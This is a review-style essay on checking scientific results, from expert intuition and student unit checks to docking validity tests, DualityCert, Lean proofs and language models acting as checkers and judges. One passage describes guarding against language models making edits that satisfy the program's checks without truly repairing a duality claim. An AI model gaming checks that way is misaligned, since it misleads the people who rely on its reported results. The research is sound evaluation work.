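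Kahneman and Klein conclude that people's confidence in an intuition is a poor guide to whether it is right, particularly when they move from tasks they know to tasks that only look similar. A specialist in particle collisions may be as confident about a model's result in fluid dynamics as about one in particle physics, but be wrong far more often.

People also accept intuitive answers that a simple check would reject. In one well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. About half the students at top American universities gave this wrong answer, as did about 90% at some less selective ones.

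### How experts and novices sort problems

Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, tested how people recognise the kind of problem they face. Eight advanced PhD students in physics and eight undergraduates who had just finished a term of mechanics grouped 24 textbook problems by how they would solve them. They had no pencil or paper, so they couldn't work out the answers first.

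Both groups made between eight and nine categories on average, but the undergraduates sorted by what was in the problem. They put two problems about rotating disks in one category and two about blocks on slopes in another. The PhD students sorted by the law needed for the solution, such as conservation of energy, even when the problems looked nothing alike. They also took longer, 45 seconds per problem compared with 30. Chi and colleagues suggest that the PhD students had to process each problem more deeply to find the law behind it.

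In a follow-up, the researchers wrote 20 problems in which the objects and the laws varied separately. Two of the problems were identical except for the question at the end. A novice sorted the set by objects and a physics professor almost entirely by laws. A fourth-year undergraduate sorted by laws but kept springs apart from other objects.

Two more novices and two physicists then explained how they would approach each problem. The physicists mentioned features that the text didn't state, such as a "before and after situation" or the absence of outside forces, while the novices mentioned words from the text, such as friction and gravity. In a separate test, eight experts and eight novices circled the words that helped them judge how hard a problem was. The experts circled fewer words, and the novices had also circled nearly all of them. So experts and novices seem to draw different conclusions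 from the same words.

In the pulley problem, a novice might see two weights and a wheel and look for a pulley formula. An expert would see a system that starts at rest, speeds up and loses no energy to friction, which suggests an energy balance.

Chi and colleagues studied small groups, and sorting problems is not the same as checking answers. In *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, Mason and Singh repeated the sorting task with three whole classes, using some of the original problems, and report contrasting findings. The division between novices and experts may therefore be less sharp than the original study suggests.

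### Whether students check their answers

Students rarely use the checks they know. *A cross-context look at upper-division student difficulties with integration* (2019) examined the exam papers of 329 university students who got far enough in a problem about gravitational, electric or magnetic potential to check their answer.

| Check | Papers with an error it would have caught | Students who wrote the check down |
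|---|---|---|
| Units | 78 | 3 |
| Limits | 62 | 10 |

Some students may have checked without writing anything, but that seems uncommon, since none of those interviewed for the same study checked their final expression without being asked. Some said they used such checks only when they were worried about an answer and had time.

When the interviewers did ask for checks, the students could do much of the checking. Five pairs judged three proposed formulas for the potential of an object, and all five checked the units and confirmed that the potential went to zero far away. Three pairs also checked the potential at the centre, which was reasonable, but they mistakenly expected it to be infinite there and so wrongly ruled out one of the formulas.

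Students found precise limits harder. On one exam, 47 of 65 students correctly said that the electric potential of a charged rod should fall off as 1/r at a great distance r. When asked to show that their own formula did this, 55 students responded. Of these, 24 expanded the formula properly, while 13 just set r to infinity and showed that the result was zero. Many wrong formulas also go to zero, as version C does for a very heavy pulley.

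Teachers often leave out the checks too. *Using math in physics* (2020) suggests that physicists check dimensions so automatically that they forget students have to learn how. *TA-designed vs. research-oriented problem solutions* (2016) looked at solutions that new graduate teaching assistants had written for beginners, and none contained a check of the answer. When the assistants compared three sample solutions, only four assistants noticed that one included a check.

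Hofmann and colleagues cite several studies in which students used checks more after explicit teaching, though the gains varied from one check to another. Students learn to check dimensions fairly early, and they have more trouble remembering the dimensions than following the logic. Learning to check special cases and limits takes sustained practice. *Blending physical knowledge with mathematical form in physics problem solving* (2018) suggests from exploratory interviews that students can often already reason about extreme cases and rough sizes, and that a small intervention, such as a prompt, may be enough to get them to do so.

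Hofmann and colleagues also surveyed 31 physicists at one university. On a scale from 0 to 1, the physicists' agreement that such methods are indispensable averaged 0.86. They rated limits (0.51) as harder for students than dimensions (0.30). They saw room to teach the methods more in their own courses and didn't expect this to be difficult.

### Losing the skill

Schwartz says he was glad to hand over routine work such as fitting curves and debugging, but he had already learned from years of it. He also says this work is one of the main ways graduate students learn. A student who hands it over from the start may never develop the sense that made Schwartz question the set-up for low-energy radiation.

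*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that if AI did all research tasks, the world would eventually stop producing experts, and people would be unable to judge unexpected results critically. It recommends that students run experiments and reproduce known results even where a model has already predicted the outcome. *AI and the Research-Education Environment of Physics* (2026) similarly argues that it is sometimes better to work by hand, because people do a physics doctorate to understand physics.

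There is little direct evidence from physics. In *Skepticism vs. Convenience* (2026), 54% of 52 physics students agreed that language models can accurately check their work for mistakes, and 23% disagreed. *How undergraduate physics students use generative AI for computational modeling* (2026) found that some students were comfortable with their results, while AI misled several others. It adds that professors can better judge AI-written code because they already know how to program and build models. Neither study shows whether anyone's skill declined.

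More direct evidence comes from other fields. In an experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students, led by Hamsa Bastani, those who practised mathematics with GPT-4 did much better during practice but scored 17% lower than other students on an exam without it. A version designed to give hints instead of answers largely avoided this loss. At four Polish clinics, doctors found precancerous growths in 28% of colonoscopies before AI assistance was introduced, and in 22% of those they performed without AI afterwards. This was not a controlled experiment, so other changes may explain part of the drop, but it suggests that even trained people can lose a skill.

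One reply to this worry is that schools and universities can teach checking directly, which the evidence supports for dimensions and, with more practice, for limits. However, the students in those studies were also learning to do the calculations, so the results don't show whether someone could learn to check without learning to calculate. Knowing what answer to expect often seems to come from having worked through similar problems, and three of the five interviewed pairs expected the wrong answer even though they had done so.

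Kahneman and Klein's conditions suggest that training this intuition would take many examples and quick, clear feedback. A teacher could hand out 20 derivations, half of them with a planted error, and reveal after each one whether it was correct. Trainees could judge far more results this way than they could derive in the same time. The exercise could also include results that were accepted but turned out to be wrong, which ordinary work rarely reveals.

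Training of this kind would be better for learning to choose checks than for learning to notice unexpected oddities, because a teacher can plant only errors that somebody has thought of. Trainees would also have to keep using the skill afterwards. Kahneman and Klein cite evidence that people supervising an automatic system become more passive and less watchful, a tendency known as automation bias. Mixing a few known errors into the real results might help keep supervisors alert, since anyone who missed one would find out the same day.

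## Checks written as software rules

Experts can also pass on their knowledge as codified checks, which are written so exactly that a program can run them without judgement. For the pulley, a program might run the swap test with weights of 3 and 2 kg and reject any formula whose two results don't sum to within a billionth of zero.

Whoever writes this program does two of the expert's jobs in advance by choosing a check that could fail and supplying the expected answer. The program can then repeat both jobs for thousands of formulas with very little computation. But it can't detect that one of the pulleys has a ratchet, which makes the test invalid, or anything else that the rule doesn't mention. The Trail of Bits tool for unit errors only partly fits the definition, because a language model makes its comparisons.

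### Tests for drug molecules

Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket in a protein. Docking programs predict the position and shape a molecule takes there, called its pose. Researchers usually count a pose as accurate if its atoms are, on average, within 2 ångströms of their measured positions. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and neighbouring atoms in a molecule are typically 1 to 2 ångströms apart.

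A pose can meet this standard and still be impossible, for example because a ring that should be flat is bent or the drug overlaps the protein. *PoseBusters* (Buttenschoen, Morris and Deane, 2023) describes 18 tests for such faults. Some check that the program hasn't changed the molecule's formula or bonds. Others check its geometry. For example, the atoms of a flat ring must lie within 0.25 ångströms of a shared plane, and bond lengths may fall at most 25% outside their accepted range.

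Buttenschoen and colleagues chose these limits so that nearly all measured structures would pass. One test compares the energy of the pose with the average energy of 50 other shapes of the same molecule. An earlier study had rejected poses above 7 times the average, a limit that about 95% of measured molecules met. Buttenschoen's team raised the limit to 100 times, which rejected only one measured molecule from each of their two test sets. The higher limit makes false alarms rarer but lets more strained molecules through.

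They then tested two conventional docking programs and five that learn from known structures. These are some of the results on 85 well-studied complexes, most of which were in the learned programs' training data.

| Program | Accurate poses | Accurate and passed every test |
|---|---|---|
| Gold (conventional) | 67% | 64% |
| AutoDock Vina (conventional) | 58% | 56% |
| DiffDock (learned) | 72% | 47% |
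| Uni-Mol (learned) | 45% | 12% |
| TankBind (learned) | 59% | 6% |

DiffDock ranked first on accuracy alone, but it lost that lead when the tests rejected a third of its accurate poses. The name of the failed test showed developers what to fix. Uni-Mol often got bond lengths wrong, while EquiBind tended to make the drug and protein overlap. On 308 newer complexes, DiffDock produced an accurate pose that passed the tests in only 12% of cases, compared with 55% for Gold and 58% for AutoDock Vina.

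Learned programs that predict the protein and the drug together have since overtaken the conventional ones. *Assessing the potential of deep learning for protein-ligand docking* found that these newer models outperformed older methods on the 130 PoseBusters complexes published after the models' training data ended. *Pearl* (2025), a company's report on its own model, gives a score of 84.7% on the PoseBusters set for poses that are both accurate and valid, compared with 74.2% for a rival, Boltz-1x. These scores count the best of five predictions. Requiring validity lowered Pearl's score by only 0.4%.

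Some newer models do worse. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 made five predictions for each of 66 targets from a prediction contest, and for 26% of the targets none was physically valid, according to Qurat-ul-ain, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Projection for Physically Valid Biomolecular Diffusion Models*. They used the Boltz developers' criteria, which overlap with those of PoseBusters but aren't identical. *Blitz* (2026) reports the two measures separately.

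Qurat-ul-ain and colleagues, who include one of the creators of PoseBusters, also found a way to make every prediction pass. Models like AlphaFold 3 start from random atom positions and remove the randomness over 200 steps. In each of the last 40 steps, the new program pushes overlapping atoms apart and repairs distorted molecules, moving each atom by at most 0.45 ångströms per correction. In the runs the researchers examined, the model undid about 92% of each correction at the next step, but the rest accumulated. The same corrections had almost no effect during the earlier, noisier steps.

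With the corrections, two models reached 100% validity on five sets of test structures, while their accuracy stayed about the same. The corrections enforced the tests, but a drug with perfect bond lengths can still be in the wrong place. *Few-step Cofolding with All-Atom Flow Maps* (Scarpellini, Shprints and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that uses the tests in a similar way, steering predictions towards poses with fewer violations.

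The value of a pass also depends on which tests ran. *From Benchmark to Bench* (2026) describes an AI agent for drug discovery that runs only the 12 PoseBusters tests on the drug molecule itself, so a drug that overlapped its protein could pass all of them. *Blending experimental electron density information to protein-ligand interaction* (2026) uses a newer version with 22 tests for docking. Two of these only confirm that the files load, and six pass automatically because the input contains no water or helper molecules, so only 14 could find a fault in the pose.

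### Checking a duality claim

Experiments can eventually test a predicted pose, but none are available in parts of theoretical physics, where consistency checks are the main evidence. *DualityCert* (Yu, 2026) implements one group of these checks as a program.

In a duality, two theories with different particles and forces behave identically at low energies. Nathan Seiberg proposed a family of such pairs in the 1990s, for theories in which every particle has a partner with a different spin. Proposed dualities are hard to test directly because the forces in a theory can be too strong for the usual methods of calculation. The original evidence therefore came from quantities that physicists can calculate in both theories and that must agree.

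One such quantity is an anomaly, a number that measures how quantum effects disturb a symmetry. An anomaly of this kind has the same value at every energy, so dual theories must share it. For the symmetry that matters most here, physicists calculate the anomaly by cubing the charge of each fermion (a type of particle) and adding the results. In one of Seiberg's original pairs, the first theory has quarks with three colours and five flavours. The second has quarks with two colours and five flavours, plus 25 particles called mesons.

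| Contribution | First theory | Second theory |
|---|---|---|
| Partners of the force carriers | 8 × 1³ = 8 | 3 × 1³ = 3 |
| Quarks and antiquarks | 30 × (−0.6)³ = −6.48 | 20 × (−0.4)³ = −1.28 |
| Mesons | none | 25 × (−0.2)³ = −0.20 |
| Total | 1.52 | 1.52 |

Someone who forgot the mesons would get 1.72 for the second theory, and the check would reject the pair.

DualityCert has four families of checks:

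- **Anomalies.** Anomalies that involve the forces must cancel within each theory, and the others must match between the two.
- **Interactions.** Every interaction must respect the symmetries behind the forces, and the charges in it must add up to exactly 2.
- **Central charge.** This number, a rough count of how many independent ways a theory can vary, must match.
- **Protected combinations.** Some combinations of particles should appear in both theories. The program lists those up to a certain length in each theory and compares the lists.

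A pair of theories that passes the anomaly checks can't fail the central charge check, because the program calculates the central charge from two sums of charges that the anomaly checks already compare. The comparison of combinations can raise false alarms, because a single meson in one theory corresponds to a combination of two particles in the other. Yu therefore treats this comparison as a substitute for the full test, not as a strictly necessary condition.

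The program lists 23 checks and judges 11 of them on a sample claim that passes. Of the other 12, four don't apply or run only on request, two don't exist yet, and six need information that the claim doesn't include. A claim receives a certificate if at least one check passes and none fails. The certificate also records the checks that the program didn't judge, including how the theories respond when particles gain mass and whether their lowest-energy states match. Both were part of the original evidence for Seiberg's proposal.

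### Repairing broken claims

Yu used the program to test whether language models could repair faulty claims. Yu made 145 faulty claims from pairs of theories that pass by deleting an interaction from the second theory (38 claims), reversing the sign of an interaction (13), changing a charge (52) or changing the number of colours for one force (42). A model received both theories and had to return a corrected version of the second. The table shows the share of claims repaired, averaged over three rounds of the experiment.

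| Model | One attempt | Up to five attempts, told only that the last one failed | Up to five, told which checks failed | Up to 11 separate attempts, keeping the first that passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 8% | 17% | 15% | 42% |
| Qwen-Plus | 7% | 14% | 23% | 17% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 12% | 23% | 26% | 54% |

Letting a model retry after telling it only that it had failed raised success by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek-Chat and 7.1 for Qwen-Plus. Naming the failed checks gave Qwen-Plus another 8.7 points but made no clear difference to DeepSeek-Chat or MiniMax-M2.5. When Yu replaced the names with meaningless labels, Qwen-Plus lost 6.4 of those points, so it seems to have used what the names meant. DeepSeek-Chat and MiniMax-M2.5 did best when they started afresh on each attempt and the program only filtered the results.

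The scores are low partly because, in the runs with feedback, a model's turn ended as soon as it returned an unusable answer. This happened in 32 to 45% of cases when the models were told which checks had failed. Claims with two faults were much harder to repair, and DeepSeek-Chat repaired at most 7% of them with any method.

A repair counts as a success if it passes the program's checks, so Yu had to guard against edits that satisfy the checks without restoring the duality. The program compares combinations of up to three particles while a model is working and up to five in the final test, so an edit that fixes only the smaller combinations fails. This protects 111 of the 145 claims. In the other 34, which include particles the forces don't act on, the two tests are the same. For these claims, the protection comes partly from telling the model which checks failed but not by how much. If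 it were told that a sum was 0.2 too high, the model could adjust a charge until the sum came out right.

The program also rejects an exact copy of the first theory, which would pass every comparison without repairing anything. The rule covers only exact copies. Nothing in Yu's description suggests that the rule would catch a copy with renamed particles, even though that would be the same theory.

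The program's catch rate on the 145 claims is 100% by construction, because Yu kept only damaged claims that the program rejected, so they can't show which errors it misses. Yu dropped another 52 candidates because the program's verdict wasn't the expected one. Some of them may have been real errors that the program missed. Others may have been harmless, since reversing the sign of an interaction sometimes only relabels a particle. The catch rate would be 74% (145 out of 197) if all 52 were real errors, and 100% if none were. An expert would have to examine each one to find the actual rate, which would apply only to these four kinds of damage.

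Yu also notes that the program doesn't test for one known anomaly that can make a theory with two colours inconsistent. The program checks whether the charges in a claim are consistent, but doesn't work out which charges are correct at low energies.

### Physics in a proof language

A certificate from DualityCert lists tests that a claim has passed, whereas a proof shows that a conclusion follows from its assumptions in every case, including cases nobody thought to test. Failing a test is also different from failing to find a proof, which may only mean that nobody has looked hard enough.

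Lean, the language used for the Riemann Hypothesis proof, can also check physics once someone has defined the physical quantities in it. *Lean4Physics* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides a library for this and 200 textbook and competition problems written as Lean statements. The library is based on the seven base units of the metric system and treats lengths, times and masses as different types of object. Lean should therefore reject version A of the pulley formula, which adds a moment of inertia to a mass, before anyone tries to prove it.

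Translating the problems took a lot of expert time. *Lean4Physics* required one expert to write each statement and at least two more to check it, because Lean can't verify that a statement means what its author intended. If someone writes the pulley's equation with half the correct moment of inertia, Lean will accept a valid proof of version C. So the expert still has to recognise the kind of problem and write down the laws that apply.

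The proofs were also difficult for 2025 models. With 16 attempts per problem and access to the library, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved 40.5% of the statements and Claude Sonnet 4 proved 35%. Newer models would probably do much better.

Reservoir, a catalogue of Lean projects, lists a research-level example that proves consequences of the Seiberg–Witten solution, a well-known result about a theory related to those in DualityCert. Its physical assumptions are labelled H0 to H7, so a reader can inspect them one at a time. The proof doesn't show that nature, or even the original theory, satisfies them.

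### An error in a 2006 paper

Writing a proof in Lean can also expose an error that earlier readers missed. In *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, Tooby-Smith (2026) set out to add a standard result to a physics library, taking it from a widely cited 2006 paper by Markos Maniatis and three colleagues. He chose it because he expected it to be correct and easy to translate.

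The paper concerns the two-Higgs-doublet model, which extends the accepted theory of particle physics by adding more Higgs particles. The model makes sense only if the energy of its Higgs fields can't fall without limit. In this problem, the fields have an overall size K and a direction, and the energy is

V = K·J₂ + K²·J₄

where J₂ and J₄ depend only on the direction. The 2006 paper claimed that the model is stable if, in every direction, J₄ is positive, or J₄ is zero and J₂ isn't negative. Under this condition, the energy has a lowest value in each direction. But stability requires a single lowest value for all directions together.

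Tooby-Smith found a case where these differ. The lowest energy is exactly 0 along one direction, but it can be about −33 ten degrees away and about −3,280 one degree away. It keeps falling as the angle shrinks, so there is no overall minimum even though the model meets the 2006 condition. Checking each direction separately, with the fields growing very large, would have found nothing wrong. The correct condition, which he proved in Lean, requires a single bound that holds for every direction.

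The error affects only models on the border between stable and unstable. Many physicists study only the J₄ part of the energy, for which the 2006 conclusions still hold, so Tooby-Smith expects little effect on later work. He believes this is the first non-trivial error anyone has found in a physics paper by this method. He suggests there may be many more, because this was one of the first research papers anyone had tried to translate. A single case can't establish an error rate, but he had no reason to doubt this paper when he chose it.

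He used little AI and checked the definitions himself, which gives some assurance that they mean what he intended. But finding one error in one theorem took considerable work, because he had to build up a chain of formal definitions and lemmas, starting with what a Higgs field is.

### Tests that generated code must pass

Experts can also write the tests before a program exists. In *Chain of Unit-Physics*, Sharma and Raman (2025) gave language models a list of physical tests and had them write code until it passed. The models had to calculate how long a hot mixture of hydrogen and air takes to ignite, without using the ready-made function in a chemistry library.

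The paper lists typical tests for a reactor like this one:

- The mass fractions of the chemicals add up to 1.
- Pressure, density and temperature obey the ideal gas law.
- Every quantity stays within its physical bounds.
- The amount of nitrogen doesn't change.
- The heat and reaction terms have the right units.

One model planned the work and another wrote several versions of the code. Other steps ran each version, applied the tests and sent the failures back. Four of five runs succeeded after five or six rounds of corrections, and the fifth ran out of budget. The successful code agreed with a human expert's program to within 0.0031% on average at starting temperatures from 1,300 to 2,400 K.

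ChatGPT, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two coding agents all failed the same task without the tests. Claude's program reached a temperature of about −56,000 K. Gemini's code hid such errors by returning zeros and continuing to run. But the comparison doesn't show how much the tests contributed, since the successful system also had several versions to choose from and many rounds of correction. It also covers only one task and models from 2025.

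Writing a good test is difficult. The paper gives a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁶ for checking that the mass fractions sum to 1. This is smaller than the rounding error in ordinary computer arithmetic, so a program that enforced it literally would reject correct code. For example, adding 0.1 ten times on most computers gives 0.9999999999999999, which would fail the test.

Sharma and Raman argue that when specialists write the tests, any remaining failure of the code points to a gap in the tests or in the specialists' knowledge. This is true of code that passes every test and is still wrong, because the tests must have missed some condition. It doesn't explain the run that never passed, in which the tests worked but the models ran out of attempts.

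The tests they list have such gaps. Claude's program used an energy equation for constant pressure, although the gas was in a container of fixed volume. That mistake would probably pass all five tests, because the fractions would still add up, the gas law would still hold and the units would be right. Checking that the total internal energy stays constant would catch it. In another attempt, an open model defined ignition as the moment the temperature had risen by 100 degrees, which Sharma and Raman consider wrong. The five tests would miss that too, because none of them covers the definition of ignition.

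An expert who finds such a mistake can add a test for it that every later program must pass. The list of tests grows with experience, much as the neonatal nurses' signs of infection became part of a training programme. But someone first has to notice the mistake in code that has passed every existing test. Sharma and Raman could confirm that their final code was right because a human expert had already solved the problem separately.

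## Language models as checkers

A language model can read a problem in ordinary words and comment on anything in it. Unlike a fixed rule, it might be able to choose the check, supply the expected answer and notice something odd that no rule mentions, as an expert would. The model can review its own work, a second model can review it, or the reviewing model can pass the calculations to an exact program. These arrangements have performed very differently in experiments, most of which used models that newer ones have surpassed.

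### Choosing and applying a principle

*PhySense* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models use symmetry, dimensions and limits as a physicist would. An expert can solve each of its 380 new problems in a few lines with the right principle. In one, identical resistors join the points of a 5 × 5 grid. One corner is at 0 volts, the opposite corner at V and a third corner at V/2. Reflecting the grid in the diagonal through the third corner swaps the 0 and the V, which turns every voltage v into V − v. Points on that diagonal don't move, so v = V − v there, which gives v = V/2. Without this symmetry argument, a solver has to find 22 unknown voltages.

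The researchers tested seven models from early 2025 in three ways. These are the average scores of three of them.

| Model | Problem alone | With a hint about the principle | Told to avoid long calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 8.9% | 11.6% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | 28.4% | 29.5% | 24.7% |
| o4-mini-high | 35.3% | 35.8% | 32.4% |

Naming the principle hardly helped, so Xu and colleagues suggest that the models often know which principle to use but apply it wrongly. One problem listed 26 points near a charged square plate and asked where the x and y components of the electric field are equal. Swapping x and y leaves the plate unchanged, so the components are equal wherever x = y, which is true of seven of the points. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead set up a double integral and chose two points, one of them wrong.

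Hints helped on some problems. On those containing a term too small to matter, a hint raised Claude's score from 30% to 65% and DeepSeek R1's from 30% to 55%, though o4-mini's fell from 80% to 70%. Each score covers only 20 problems.

Models also invented symmetries. With a hint, GPT-4.1 chose the right answers to a question about a chain of quantum spins, but it justified one of them with a symmetry that the chain doesn't have. A checker that made this mistake could reject a correct result for breaking the invented symmetry.

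These scores are probably out of date, since newer models solve much harder physics problems. But a model that gets the right answer through a long calculation hasn't shown that it could find a quick check for someone else's answer.

### Reviewing its own work

*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in three invented worlds, with five attempts per model in each. In one world force is proportional to speed, another follows Aristotle's mechanics, and in the third every measurable quantity shrinks by 1% per second. The models worked out rules from everyday descriptions, restated them precisely and used them to make predictions. In a new session, each model then checked its own rules and predictions for errors.

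Of the 45 attempts, 30 contained an error in the rules or predictions, and the model reported no error in 22 of those. The new session had no access to the earlier reasoning, so whatever made the mistake look right the first time probably did so again. Claude Opus 4.5 had the same trouble when Schwartz asked it to check its own calculation.

Reviewing several attempts at once doesn't solve the problem. *Test-time Scaling Techniques in Theoretical Physics* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of picking one answer from a model's 50 attempts at each problem in the TPBench set. In the self-grading method, the model graded each different answer ten times and kept the one it most often marked correct. It broke ties by comparing answers in pairs, and these comparisons were little better than chance.

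On the easiest problems in the comparison, Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 52.5% with a single attempt but only 18.2% when it graded its own attempts to choose an answer. Part of the reason is probably that the method listed each different answer once, however many attempts had reached it. A correct answer found by half the attempts therefore counted for no more than a wrong answer found once, and the grading was too poor to make up for this.

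### Adding an algebra program

Gao and colleagues also built a checker that uses SymPy, an exact algebra program. The model split each solution into steps, about eight on average, and wrote a short script for each calculation it could. SymPy ran the scripts, and the model compared the output with the solution. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| How the answer was chosen | Level 4 (14 problems) | Level 5, the hardest (11 problems) |
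|---|---|---|
| One attempt, on average | 63.3% | 29.3% |
| Self-grading | 71.4% | 27.3% |
| Most common answer | 78.6% | 36.4% |
| Step-by-step check with SymPy | 71.4% | 54.5% |
| Perfect choice among the 50 | 85.7% | 63.6% |

At level 5, the SymPy checker picked the right answer to six of the 11 problems, compared with three for self-grading and four for choosing the most common answer. The checker also did best with o4-mini-high, getting four right, compared with two for self-grading and three for the most common answer. But one problem changes the score by nine percentage points, and at level 4 choosing the most common answer did at least as well as the checker for both models.

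The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the scripts from the effect of going through the solution step by step. About 83% of the steps used a script, and Gao and colleagues credit both the scripts and the step-by-step approach.

SymPy is good at finding slips in algebra and calculus. In a cosmology problem, it recalculated an integral and showed that the solution was wrong by a factor of σ, a measure of a distribution's spread. It only partly handles approximations and limits, and it can't do the general tensor calculations needed for theories of gravity. The checker marked down some correct solutions because it couldn't confirm their advanced steps with SymPy.

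An algebra program can't check whether the starting equations are right. Suppose a solution to the pulley problem starts by wrongly halving the turning term, giving T1 − T2 = Ia/(2R²). The later algebra is correct, so SymPy will confirm that version C follows from that equation. Finding the error still requires the language model, or a person, to supply the correct equation for a turning pulley.

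### Steps that nobody writes down

A step-by-step checker can also miss a step that isn't written down, and physicists often leave out steps that other specialists find obvious. In *Grading the Unspoken*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 12 questions about arguments with missing steps in quantum field theory and string theory, and graded whether each answer supplied those steps.

Each of the ten model set-ups got the basic statement right on at least 11 questions. The number of answers that supplied the missing step ranged from one for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 11 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with seven for GPT-5.2. Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore did nearly as well on the missing step as on the basic statement, but for most of the others a correct statement was poor evidence that they could reconstruct the argument.

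One question presents two claims that seem contradictory because physicists use the word "anomaly" in two senses. When the researchers added a sentence asking whether the word meant the same in both claims, seven of the ten set-ups scored higher, two stayed the same and GPT-4.1 did worse. Qwen3.5's score rose from 0 to 4 out of 5, though another wording of the same hint raised it only to 2.

This is a single question, and most gains were one point, but the result suggests that some models could use the distinction once someone had pointed it out. Schwartz similarly found that Claude ran useful cross-checks within minutes after he named them.

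### Spotting an impossible experiment

*PHYSDOX* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether models notice flaws. It contains 683 expert-written plans for medical sensing experiments with devices such as heart monitors and radar. Of these, 232 were valid, 74 had a minor fault and 377 had a flaw that made the experiment unworkable. Six models had to label each plan valid, minor or fatal.

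Some of the flaws violate a hard limit. To record a signal accurately, a device must sample it at more than twice its highest frequency, so a muscle signal with frequencies up to 500 hertz needs more than 1,000 samples per second. Sampling at only 500 per second will distort the signal irreversibly.

The main score, macro-F1, averages over the three labels, and 100 is perfect. It is low if a model misses many plans of one type or uses a label too freely. DeepSeek V4 Flash, voting over three answers, had the best score, 53.0. Calling every plan fatal would score 23.7. A program that searches for telltale keywords scored 43.0, but the researchers tuned it on the correct labels.

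These are the shares of fatal flaws that people and models labelled as fatal, with the model settings Liu and colleagues chose for this comparison.

| Who checked the plans | Fatal flaws caught |
|---|---|
| Two experts | 96.5% |
| Three graduate students | 93.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 79.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 60.7% |
| People without training | 50.9% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 43.2% |

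GPT-5.5 had a high catch rate, but it labelled 54.6% of all the plans correctly, slightly below the 55.2% it would have got by calling every plan fatal. On average, the models found a fault in about one in five valid plans.

One of the missed plans used radar to measure breathing, with a 5 mm aluminium plate between the radar and the person. Metal blocks the waves, so no later processing could recover the signal. The rest of the plan was standard and complete, from the filters to the comparison with medical instruments. Liu and colleagues think that models treat a complete, professional-looking procedure as evidence that the experiment will work. Experts make much the same mistake when they check a draft less carefully because it looks polished.

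Two people reviewed 76 plans with fatal flaws that the best set-up had missed. In 41 cases the model's reasoning did not mention the flaw, and in the other 35 it mentioned the flaw but rated it as less serious. An explicit question about the flaw might fix the first kind of error, which is a failure to detect it, while the second comes from failing to work out how the flaw affects the experiment.

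In another test, the models also received a report from a program that checked some of the conditions with fixed rules. False alarms on valid plans fell from 23% to 14%, but five of the six models also caught fewer fatal flaws. GPT-5.5's catch rate fell from 83.0% to 74.8%. The models may have treated a clean report as evidence that the whole plan was valid, although the rules covered only some of the conditions. It may be safer to run the rules separately and ask the model only about the conditions they don't cover.

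Newer models might do much better. In Yang and Wang's test, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol rejected all 70 impossible beams and disks. But a model could check those problems by calculating a known kind of limit from the figures given, whereas the radar plan's flaw was one detail in a long procedure.

### Asking a second model

A different model can catch mistakes the first one missed, but it is hard to know in advance which to trust. In the invented-worlds test, a Claude model and a GPT model judged every answer separately, and people decided the cases where the two models disagreed.

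| World | Disagreements | Claude judge right | GPT judge right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force proportional to speed | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| Aristotle's mechanics | 17 | 3 | 14 |
| Everything shrinks | 18 | 12 | 6 |

Someone who had tested the judges only on Aristotle's mechanics would have picked the wrong judge for the other two worlds. The judges also had to look for banned words in the answers, which an ordinary text search would do exactly. In the third world, the GPT judge sometimes quoted words that weren't in the answer or objected to words that weren't on the list.

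People examined only the answers on which the judges disagreed. If both judges accepted the same mistake, nobody looked at it.

### Errors that models share

Language models often seem to make the same mistakes as each other. One measure of this is how often two models choose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Models guessing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used this measure and found more agreement between models from the same developer or with the same underlying design. Accurate models also agreed more in their errors, so choosing two strong models doesn't ensure that their errors are independent.

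*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors can weaken a majority vote. When models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of them, but the vote did not always select it.

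In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) studied ten models acting as judges. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, where 0 means their errors are unrelated and 1 means they always err together. By the formula used earlier for repeated estimates, ten such judges are equivalent to 10/(1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation would never bring the equivalent number of independent judges to five. The correlation was higher among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies.

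A second checker can still be useful at that level of correlation. In the earlier example, two independent checks each missed 40% of the 20 wrong results, so 16%, or about 3.2, got past both. If their misses had a correlation of 0.21, the share getting past both would be 0.16 + 0.21 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 21%, which is about 4.2 results. With a correlation of 0.8, about 7 would get past both, compared with 8 past one checker alone, so the second would add very little.

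The most important correlation is between the errors of the model that produced the result and those of the model that checks it. A wrong result reaches the checker because the first model accepted it as plausible, and a checker trained on the same texts may accept it too. In the pulley problem, the error both models would accept is probably the familiar massless-pulley formula. The other models also missed the stray log(4π) in Claude's calculation for Schwartz.

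Shared training may not be the only cause of correlated errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found them between language models and a different type of automated judge when both graded work against written criteria. It lists several possible causes, including unstated conventions and disagreement among the human graders, but its data can't separate them. Wrong answer keys can also inflate the measured correlation, because every model that gives the right answer is then marked as making the same error.

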